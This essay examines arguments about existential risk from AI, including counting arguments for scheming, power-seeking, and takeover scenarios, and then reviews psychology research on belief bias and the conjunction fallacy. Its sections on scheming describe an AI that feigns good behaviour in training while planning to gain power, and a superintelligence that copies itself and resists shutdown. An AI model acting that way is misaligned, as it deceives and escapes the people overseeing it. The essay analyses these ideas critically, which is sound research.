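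Defenders of the risk argument can reasonably answer part of this criticism by pointing out that Thorstad requires the claim to hold for a wide range of agents, which is more than the argument needs. Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough for a catastrophe. But the weaker claim still requires evidence about the systems companies will train, which the theorem doesn't provide.

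Thorstad's own evidence about real systems is thin. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it could carry out such a plan.

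### Counting possible schemers

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible. But according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, it is easy to read Stuart Armstrong's version as a claim that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. Anyone who reads it that way can then try to work out which kind of motivation is most likely by counting how many there are of each kind.

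*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of counting arguments. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Carlsmith discussed an argument like this in a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share our aims while planning to gain power. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well during training and wait. A system that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific kind of goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

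*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, gives a counterexample to the counting argument, which predicts what training will produce from the number of possibilities of each kind. A large neural network can fit its training examples in a huge number of ways, and most of them would give wrong answers on new examples, a failure known as overfitting. The counting argument therefore implies that trained networks should almost always overfit. They usually do well on new examples, so the number of possibilities is a bad guide to what training produces.

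In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to creationist calculations like the one Scott Alexander discussed. Those calculations assume a random draw, but neither natural selection nor training is a random draw.

One reply to Belrose and Pope is that networks avoid overfitting because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it. Expecting overfitting was reasonable before those methods existed, and we may now be in the same position with scheming. Defenders of the counting argument can also count settings of a network's parameters instead of possible behaviours. Simple behaviours may then get much more weight, because many different settings produce them. This count no longer predicts overfitting, but it predicts scheming only if schemers are also simple in the relevant sense, which needs a separate argument.

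The comparison with overfitting is also weak because a scheming model would try to pass the tests meant to catch it. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on examples it hasn't seen, and they can then change the training. Experience with overfitting therefore gives good reason to distrust the counting argument, but less reason to expect that developers would notice scheming and correct it.

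Experiments on simple agents support a middle position. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right and ignored it. Collecting the coin and running right had worked equally well in training, so the agent could learn the wrong goal, as people who make counting arguments would expect. But the problem became much smaller when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, so the details of training mattered more than the number of goals consistent with it.

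The strict version of the counting argument, which treats all possible goals as equally likely, now looks very weak. Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorem, also rejects the prominent counting arguments for scheming. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, on which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He welcomed the criticism and considers experiments the most promising source of evidence. If the looser version fails too, scheming could still be likely for some other reason.

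### Missing steps and forces of unknown strength

In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, reviewed the classic arguments, which come mainly from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a debate about whether AI would improve itself explosively. In one written version of his criticism, he discusses whether very capable AI would emerge suddenly. This matters because a gradual process would give people more chances to see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and learn to prevent it.

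*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments he criticises don't appear in the classic texts, and that his interview lacks precise wording and references. One of the people behind the interview pointed to four documents where Garfinkel had written up parts of his case. The critic had seen them but dismissed them early on, conceded that this might have been a mistake, and promised to read them carefully. The exchange didn't settle whether Garfinkel had treated the texts fairly. But many people learn the arguments from conversation, so a flaw in the popular version matters even if the texts avoid it.

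Garfinkel has also questioned the idea that humanity might "lose control of its future". In notes on an online forum, he points out that nobody chose the spread of farming or the rise of states and slavery, so in a fairly strong sense people have never controlled their future. The phrase could instead mean that individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that people will miss a rare chance to take control. Both could happen even if every AI system does roughly what its users intend. A commenter suggested restating the original worry as misaligned AI destroying humanity's *potential* to control its future, which is clearer and doesn't assume that humanity has been in control so far.

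Grace's list of gaps in the basic case for AI risk, which supplied some of the faults in the toy argument, also includes missing quantities. Even if AI systems are under some pressure to become more consistent in pursuing their goals, a reader can't tell whether this leads to disaster without knowing how fast the pressure would change a particular system and how consistent a system must be before it is dangerous. Grace describes a case where the pressure achieves nothing. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it sets their values equal, which leaves its preferences just as inconsistent as before.

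Grace has suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong. For example, they may assume that any pressure to build systems with goals will produce such systems arbitrarily quickly, or that a regulation is worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. She called this a weak guess and a possibly unfair diagnosis, but readers can easily check for the pattern by asking how large each force is and what opposes it. For instance, Grace agrees that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal if it took no effort or resources. But it would take an enormous amount of both, so the question is how much less an AI system would need.

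Some people argue that human values are fragile, because a future that left out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could be terrible. Grace replies that a face without a nose would also look terrible, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A commenter objected that values are much harder to observe than faces. A system learns values only from people's behavior, which includes their mistakes, and it is harder to test whether the system has learned the right values. This seems a strong objection to the comparison, though it doesn't show that errors in learning values would be catastrophic.

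Grace also ran the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from those of humanity, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet most people don't expect them to destroy the world. Defenders can answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Grace accepts that there may be such a difference but says the argument must then mention it. That is a reasonable demand, and it seems fairly easy to meet in this case.

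Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She warns that others may already have filled some of the gaps, and commenters have tried to fill several. One argued that competition will favour systems that pursue their goals harder, because a system with the goal "accumulate money" will earn more than one with the goal "behave like a human investor". This gives the direction of the pressure but again not its strength.

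### Three popular arguments for worrying less

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected such arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, wrote them out as numbered premises, and looked for faults in each.

Critics of the focus on existential risk often say that it distracts from the harm AI does now. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They found little evidence that the talk causes these things. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. The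 argument also assumes that attention to one problem takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics and current harms had held steady or grown. This suggests that the assumption is wrong, though interest might have grown more without the competition.

The argument also doesn't show that existential risk is low. Even if it were sound, it would show only that people talk about the risk too much or in an unhelpful way.

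Another popular argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses, such as recklessness and poor judgement. Its proponents conclude that there is little need to study AI takeover, because we already have good reasons to reduce those weaknesses. Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample, in which many researchers each act sensibly but their combined results are dangerous. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human weakness. But if every harm from technology counts as the result of human weakness, the first premise is trivial and gives no guidance. We may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter most.

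The last argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints where it can stop a dangerous AI, because people must decide to build it, give it resources, automate the economy and leave it switched on. Steven Pinker's advice about a "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, since new abilities are hard to predict, and may not cooperate even if they do. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in an open letter in 2023. The reconstructed argument concludes only that humans *can* prevent disaster, but a case for low risk must show that they probably will. Critics find the same error, treating what is possible as probable, in arguments for high risk.

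Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could manipulate markets, hack weapons systems, copy itself and make itself nearly impossible to switch off. Most of this follows from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. They don't estimate how much better it would have to be or what defenders would do, so Grace's question about the size of a force applies here too.

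The reconstructions don't attribute the full arguments to anyone in particular, so a critic such as Pinker could say that the faulty premises aren't his. The authors acknowledge this weakness. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers can check the premises themselves, so this affiliation is no reason to reject the analysis, but they might also want a sceptic's version of the arguments.

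Writers who warn of catastrophe also sometimes leave their premises unstated. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, for relying on an extended metaphor, and says they "do not cleanly lay out their premises". A critic then has to supply the premises and may refute an argument that nobody made.

### Imprecise concepts and the selection of arguments

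The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who thinks AI risk is important but distrusts very high estimates of it, worries about long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts, even when he hasn't found a particular flaw. His example from outside AI is the argument that a tax on land value can't distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. This argument has persuaded many people, but in practice someone has to measure the value of the land separately from the buildings on it, which can introduce inefficiency.

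Sempere thinks that something similar may have happened with AI. Many of the early arguments were about idealised reasoners that are very different from today's neural networks, and it isn't clear which conclusions carry over. He also accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous but doubts that this tells us much about systems in the near future. The obvious reply is that the safety of a weak system today doesn't guarantee the safety of a stronger one later. If the danger is further off, people still need to use the extra time to prepare.

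Sempere also worries about which arguments people invent and pass on. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and he sees no comparable group working on the other side. People who find the idea absurd usually leave. A newcomer will then meet many polished arguments for risk and only improvised objections, whichever side is right. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on objecting to it, and the defenders have an answer to every common objection.

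A commenter replied that people in this community search harder for flaws in their own arguments than apologists do. The field is also fairly old, so any new argument is less likely to change the overall picture. Outside the community, social pressure pushes against these arguments, because machines that kill everyone sound like science fiction.

There is some evidence that selection favours sceptical arguments too. Swoboda and colleagues note that newspapers and opinion pages often cover criticism of existential risk, while academics have rarely examined it closely. Journalists need short, quotable arguments, which do not always survive close scrutiny. Sceptics also share collections of writing they like. *Against doom and pause AI* is a reading list of sceptical work that its author describes as a review of "who has written what that I think is correct", so someone who starts there will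 get as one-sided a selection as someone who starts with Yudkowsky.

Selection may also affect which *risks* people worry about. Garfinkel suggests that many possible catastrophes at first seem as if they might have a 10% chance of happening, and that understanding them better would make us worry less about roughly nine in ten of them. Climate change is relatively easy to study, so researchers have ruled out many of the worst possibilities. AI is hard to study, so the initial worry remains. He doesn't conclude that the worry is irrational. Until someone can study the risk better, there is still a small chance that it is very serious, which may be a good reason to work on AI first.

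None of these writers measured how strong the selection is on either side. Selection gives readers a reason to discount the number of arguments they have heard and their feeling that one side always wins, but it doesn't show whether a particular argument is sound. Sempere expected it to affect his own essay too, because he had spent a few days on it and the AI safety community could easily spend a few weeks arguing against it.

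## How well confidence tracks whether an argument is valid

Several of the critics in these disputes found a fault by examining a step that other readers had passed over. Most people reading a long argument stop to examine only the steps that feel doubtful. This works if bad steps feel more doubtful than good ones. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly with very short arguments.

### Calibration and resolution

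Confidence can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are right. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right judgements from the wrong ones.

Suppose seven of an argument's ten steps are valid. A reader who is 70% confident in every step is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because equal confidence in every step doesn't show which three to recheck. Another reader is 99% confident in each valid step and 90% confident in each invalid one. This reader is badly overconfident but has perfect resolution, and would find every error by rechecking the three steps they were least confident in. Resolution therefore matters more than calibration for finding errors, although calibration matters more for deciding how far to trust the conclusion.

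According to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a paper on the confidence of language models, decades of research suggest that people lean towards overconfidence in most domains. This finding is about calibration and doesn't show whether people have good resolution, meaning whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

### Experiments with syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, such as "all writers are gardeners, all chemists are writers, so all chemists are gardeners". Psychologists like syllogisms because logic determines which are valid. In 2006, Jody Shynkaruk and Valerie Thompson gave people twelve of them and asked whether each conclusion followed. Participants had ten seconds to answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then had a minute to reconsider before answering and rating again.

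*Metacognitive Judgments and Syllogistic Reasoning* (Bajšanski, Močibob and Valerjev, 2014) reports an experiment in which the correlations between confidence and accuracy were very small or nonexistent. Extra time made people more confident, but this increase was unrelated to any increase in accuracy. People tended to change the answers they felt least sure of, whether or not those answers were wrong. They were more confident about believable or unbelievable conclusions than about neutral ones containing nonsense words, but only the unbelievable conclusions improved their accuracy.

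All twelve syllogisms had almost the same form. If they were about equally hard, that could hide a real relationship between confidence and accuracy. Bajšanski and colleagues therefore used syllogisms of varying difficulty. In six earlier studies, about 90% of people had drawn a correct conclusion from the easiest pair of premises and about 1% from the hardest. The hardest pair has the form "all dentists are cyclists; no painters are dentists". It follows that some cyclists, namely the dentists, are not painters, provided that there are any dentists.

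In the first experiment, 40 psychology students wrote down a conclusion for each of 24 pairs of premises, or wrote that nothing followed. The students got about half right. Their average confidence was 5.15 out of 7 for right answers and 4.61 for wrong ones. They were right 63% of the time when they gave the top rating and 43% of the time when they gave the middle one.

The researchers measured resolution with a statistic called gamma. It uses every pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same student, except pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong one does. It is 1 for perfect resolution and 0 for none. The average here was 0.31, which means the right answer had the higher confidence in roughly 65% of these pairs.

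In a second experiment, students picked a conclusion from a list of five options, and gamma fell to 0.13, too low to distinguish from zero. They gave 41% of their wrong answers a confidence of 6 or 7. In a third, students looked at the premises for ten seconds and predicted whether they would solve the problem, and gamma was 0.07. People may judge a step better when they have to produce the conclusion themselves, but this is only a guess, because the first experiment also used different syllogisms and was done on paper.

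On syllogisms that most people get wrong, people can be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. This happened in an earlier experiment with the three sets of syllogisms that *The Relationship between Consistency and Consensuality in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Bajšanski and Žauhar, 2019) used: some that most people get right, some that about half get right, and some that most get wrong.

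In the 2019 study, 70 psychology students gave the first answer that came to mind for 24 syllogisms, then reconsidered each for as long as they liked. On the set that most people get wrong, reconsidering reduced accuracy from 32% to 20%. On the easy set, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, which could be chance. The students changed 47% of the first answers that went against the majority but only 16% of those that agreed with it. When they gave the popular answer and kept it, their average confidence rose from 71% to 86%, on a scale where 50% meant guessing.

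Bajšanski and Žauhar explain this with a model by the psychologist Asher Koriat. In this model, people answering a question draw on a few of the considerations that could come to mind, and they feel more confident the more these agree. People with similar backgrounds draw from much the same set of considerations, so they tend to feel surest of the popular answer. Someone who thinks about the question again often draws from the same set.

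A step with a hidden error resembles a syllogism from the third set. Most readers misjudge it, and they may well be more confident than the few who notice the error. On the easy set, however, the dissenters were wrong, so this doesn't show that a lone dissenter is usually right.

In a 2009 experiment, Prowse Turner and Thompson taught half of their participants what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and that the same premises can fit more than one situation. The trained group solved more problems and estimated their own scores better, because their accuracy rose towards their overall confidence, which stayed the same. The training did much less to help them recognise which particular problems they were likely to get wrong.

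### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, many people call this syllogism valid: "All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers." It is invalid, because it has the same form as "All cats have hearts. All mice have hearts. Therefore, all mice are cats."

The figures below are the shares of arguments that participants accepted as valid in an influential experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, as reported in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018).

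| Conclusion | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

Participants accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when they believed the conclusion. When they didn't, they accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones. For about three decades, most theories of belief bias explained why people reason better about conclusions they find hard to believe. One theory was that people check an argument only if they don't like its conclusion, and otherwise accept it.

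The difference between the percentages of valid and invalid arguments that a reader accepts can be a misleading measure of how well the reader tells them apart. Signal detection theory assumes that each argument gives the reader an impression of strength, which is higher on average for valid arguments, and that the reader accepts any argument whose impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the reader can tell valid from invalid. If this distance is 1, a reader with one threshold accepts 84% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones. With a much lower threshold, the same reader accepts 99% and 93%. The difference shrinks from 34 points to 6, although the reader is just as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

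Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants had rated each argument on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". The distance between valid and invalid arguments in how strong they seemed was practically the same for believable conclusions (0.62) and unbelievable ones (0.67). Given a random valid argument and a random invalid one, the valid one would seem stronger about 67% of the time for believable conclusions and 68% for unbelievable ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

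This evidence suggests that believing a conclusion makes people more willing to accept an argument for it but doesn't generally affect their ability to judge whether the argument is valid. In the original experiment, people couldn't tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all when they believed the conclusion. That result remains under the better model, but the pattern didn't hold across the 22 studies.

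If this carries over to AI risk, people who already expect a catastrophe will accept too many bad arguments for it, and people who find the idea absurd will reject too many good ones. Neither group will be better than the other at telling good arguments from bad, so a sceptic who rejects an argument hasn't necessarily examined it more closely than a believer who accepts it. Very able reasoners may be an exception. In one earlier study, participants with higher cognitive ability were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable, while those with lower ability were not.

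### Everyday arguments and one's own side

The beliefs about roses in these experiments mattered little to the participants. Myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments and evidence more favourably when they support one's own position, concerns beliefs that do matter to people. Researchers have reported related effects of motivation on reasoning in hundreds of studies. In one of them, evidence against people's stated religious beliefs sometimes strengthened those beliefs.

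Belief also affects how people judge ordinary arguments, where the reasons may support a claim without proving it. In a 1996 study by the psychologist Victoria Shaw, people who produced objections to informal arguments mostly questioned whether the premises were true and paid less attention to whether they supported the claim. They did better when Shaw asked them to rate the believability of the premises and the strength of the argument separately. So part of the problem may be that people judge whether the premises are true, which is easier than judging whether they support the claim.

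People can be good at spotting faults when the arguments are short and the faults are familiar. In a Finnish experiment, 58 volunteers judged whether everyday arguments were strong or weak. One weak argument was that petting cats relieves stress, so cat owners are more easygoing than other people. Participants made very few mistakes, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the half asked to think carefully and the half asked to follow their first impressions. When participants made a mistake, they tended to move the mouse towards the correct button before clicking the wrong one. This suggests some part of their thinking had registered the fault, although the experiment did not measure confidence.

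The researchers had made the task easier by removing doubtful cases. Three experts in argumentation and philosophy rated all the items beforehand, and the researchers dropped any item that one of the experts found hard to assess or that the experts clearly disagreed about. They kept only 29 of the 57 arguments they had meant to be reasonable. Arguments about AI risk are more like the dropped ones, since experts still disagree about many of them.

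### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

If people's confidence doesn't come from the logic, a leading explanation is that it comes from fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. According to *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, a review of how people monitor their own reasoning, an answer that comes quickly and easily creates a strong feeling that it is right.

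In the second syllogism experiment by Bajšanski and colleagues, people felt surest about the problems they answered fastest. Across the 24 problems, the correlation between time and confidence was −0.73, while the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.14. People did somewhat better on the problems they answered fast, so fluency was of some use as a cue, but they relied on it far more than its link to accuracy justified.

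Koriat (2008) describes research in which people were more confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions when the answers came to them quickly, whether or not those answers were correct. In one of these studies, Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay showed people possible answers beforehand, and people then gave those answers faster and with more confidence, even when they were wrong. Someone who has heard the same argument about AI twenty times may therefore find it more convincing without learning anything new about whether it is sound.

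Coherence probably works in a similar way. In Koriat's model, confidence comes from agreement among the considerations that come to mind, and a well-written argument supplies considerations that agree with one another. Coherence can also make a detailed story seem more probable than a vaguer version, even though adding details can't make a story more probable.

People also mistake a general sense of how something works for an ability to explain it, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the standard experiment, people rate how well they understand something such as a zipper, try to explain step by step how it works, and then rate their understanding again, usually lower. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes people's understanding of how things work as remarkably coarse and full of gaps, and says most people overestimate it.

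The same thing happens with politics. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the economics blogger Kling quotes a study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which people tried to explain in detail how a policy would work. Afterwards, they thought they understood the policy less well and held more moderate views about it. Listing their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not have these effects. This suggests that anyone who believes that training will produce power-seeking AI, or that market pressure will prevent it, could test that belief by trying to describe the mechanism from start to finish. Listing more reasons may not change their confidence.

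A drop in confidence may not show where someone's understanding has gaps. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies in which explaining one thing made people less confident about others. For example, after people tried to explain how a zipper works, they thought they knew less about how snow forms. The paper treats this as a challenge to the usual account, which is that explaining something makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of that thing. If explaining mainly makes people more modest in general, it could improve their calibration without improving their resolution much.

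### Evidence that people can sense validity

Confidence tracked validity better in other experiments. *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 1997) found that people were more confident in their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. Quayle and Ball concluded that invalid problems take more mental effort. If so, a reader could treat a sense of strain as a mild warning that an argument is invalid. But in a later study by the same researchers, participants still accepted 73% of invalid syllogisms.

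People also seem to notice simple logic when they are trying to ignore it. *When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016) reports an experiment in which 45 students judged arguments. One argument, for example, had the premises that happy children cry and that a certain child is happy. On some trials the students had to say whether the conclusion followed, and on others only whether it was believable. For the simplest type of argument, they judged believability correctly 93% of the time when logic and belief supported the same answer, but only 63% of the time when they conflicted. Across all the arguments, average confidence was also slightly lower when logic and belief conflicted (2.35 versus 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 3).

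In another set of experiments, reported in *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues asked participants how much they liked a sentence or how bright it looked on the screen, without asking them to judge an argument. Sentences that followed logically from the preceding ones got higher ratings for both. The researchers took this as evidence of an implicit, possibly intuitive sensitivity to logic.

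Later work suggests that people were responding to something that only looks like logic. For *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments, with 113, 137 and 254 participants, that included invalid arguments that look valid. An example of this general kind is "If a child is happy, it laughs; this child is laughing; so it is happy", which is invalid because children also laugh for other reasons. Such arguments interfered with people's judgements of believability as much as valid ones did. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* reports five experiments in which people again liked valid conclusions more, but the effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for surface features of the wording.

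Confidence based on an argument's surface features can still be useful where those features usually go with validity, as in many simple arguments. It should be much less useful in a long essay, where an author can write "therefore" between two sentences even when the second doesn't follow from the first.

Some experiments have found that confidence does track whether an answer is right. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) used three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In two studies with about 150 students in total, people were more confident when they were right. They were much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on general-knowledge questions than on these problems,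 though they underestimated how many general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly.

Participants overestimated how many of the tricky problems they had solved. In the first study, students thought they had solved an average of 2.41 of the three, but they had solved 1.86. They were about as confident in their wrong answers to these problems as in their correct answers to the general-knowledge questions. Confidence may therefore help a reader decide which steps to check when the steps use the same type of reasoning, but comparing a tempting inference with a half-remembered fact could lead the reader to check the wrong one.

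### From short puzzles to long arguments

Most participants in these experiments were students with little reason to care about the answers. In two of the syllogism experiments, they worked through 24 problems in about twenty minutes. An expert reading a fifty-page report on AI risk can spend days on it, take notes, look for counterexamples and ask colleagues. The expert also has relevant knowledge and probably reasons better than the average student. In the first experiment by Bajšanski and colleagues, students who solved more syllogisms also tended to have better resolution, with a correlation of 0.52, though the correlation was weaker in the second experiment.

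The tasks differ too. Participants had to treat the premises as true and consider only whether the conclusion followed. Readers of a long informal argument must also decide whether the premises are true and how strongly they support the next step. Mata's results suggest that people's confidence may be a better guide to facts than to tricky inferences. But this may not hold for premises about future AI systems, because most of them aren't settled the way answers to general-knowledge questions are.

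Other differences make the expert's task harder. Belief bias tends to grow as syllogisms become more complex, although not in every study, and a fifty-page argument is far more complex than any syllogism. Experts on both sides of the AI risk debate often have careers or reputations that depend on the conclusion, unlike the participants in these experiments, so myside bias is a greater risk for them. Because feedback is so slow, they also have little chance to learn when to trust the feeling that a step is fine.

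Expertise may not remove the illusion of explanatory depth either. Keil suggests that scientists' understanding may not differ much from that of laypeople, and that science succeeds partly because scientists learn to use what others understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists also overestimate how well they understand their own explanations. Both arguments are by analogy and rest mainly on experiments with laypeople.

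None of these experiments measured experts' confidence in each step of a long argument, though researchers have planted errors in scientific manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers caught. It is therefore uncertain how well the results apply to experts reading long arguments. Confidence is probably a weak but not worthless guide in general, and a poor one for errors that most readers share. A reader with time to recheck only five steps out of fifty should include some that felt obvious, especially if the conclusion depends heavily on them.

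## Why detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are

Much writing about AI risk tells a story of how events could unfold, and a good story is usually more coherent than an argument. Each detail is one more thing that has to be true, yet people often judge the more detailed version more probable. Rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

### The Linda problem

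Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

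Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well each statement fits the description. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the fit. When they described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

The error was hard to remove. When the first statement spelled out that Linda the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, 57% of a new group still rated the conjunction higher. When students chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Training in statistics helped when people rated both statements, and only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. But the training made no difference when people saw only one of the two. Readers of a detailed scenario usually see only that scenario, without a vaguer version to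 compare it with.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Both groups chose from nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

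The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.) The more detailed event got an estimate more than three times as high, although it can't happen unless the simpler one does. A 30% fall in American oil consumption also got a lower estimate alone (0.22%) than together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%).

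Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further off. The second group may have found the story too convincing, or the first group may have overlooked a real way for relations to break down.

The invasion probably had this effect because it would explain the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the pair. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man being over 55. Most events in an AI scenario are there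 to explain the next one, and this is the kind of detail that misleads people most.

### Chains of steps and lists of alternatives

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between betting on a single event and on a combination of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that several things would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their estimates stayed too close to the probability of a single component event.

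Suppose 90% of the balls in a bag are red and you put each ball back after drawing it. The chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 48%, but the 90% makes it seem higher. If only 10% of the balls are red, the chance of drawing at least one red ball in seven draws is 52%, but the 10% makes it seem lower.

Experts make the first of these mistakes in their own field. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, gave 215 physicians two-step medical problems. In one, a baby had to turn to a better position during labour and then be delivered normally from that position. Obstetricians put the chance of both happening about 13 percentage points above the product of their own estimates for the two steps. Lung specialists judging whether a biopsy would find cancer were about 20 points too high. Altogether, 78% of the physicians gave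 answers that broke the conjunction rule.

Physicians did little better when they estimated the two steps first, although Arkes and colleagues had expected them to improve. Of the obstetricians who did this, 70% still broke the rule, compared with 75% of those who gave the overall estimate first, a difference that could easily be chance. Only one physician in the study gave exactly the product of the two steps. More experience with the component events may not help much either. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that it did not reduce the overestimation. An author who lists the steps of an argument and then judges the conclusion by feel may therefore be about as overconfident as one who never listed them.

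### How the description changes the estimate

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis and s(A) is the support for the alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

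Breaking a hypothesis into its parts, which they call unpacking, tends to increase its support, because each part brings its own evidence to mind.

For example, suppose a major power cut next winter has a support of 1 in someone's mind and no power cut has a support of 9. The person judges the probability of a power cut to be 1/10, or 10%. Now suppose we divide power cuts by main cause into storms, equipment failure, sabotage and anything else, with supports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If one question lists all four causes, their total support is 1.6, and the judged probability rises to 1.6/10.6, or 15%. If the person judges each cause separately, and the support for the alternative stays at 9 each time, the answers are about 6.3%, 5.3%, 3.2% and 2.2%, which add up to 17%. They should add up to 10%, because each power cut has only one main cause.

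Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If we list reasons the power might stay on, such as mild weather, new cables and spare capacity, the support for that outcome might rise from 9 to 14. The judged probability of a power cut then falls to 1/15, or about 7%.

Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions, and that when there are only two possibilities, people's judged probabilities add up to 100%. Someone's probabilities for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" could therefore add up correctly and still change once the routes to catastrophe are listed.

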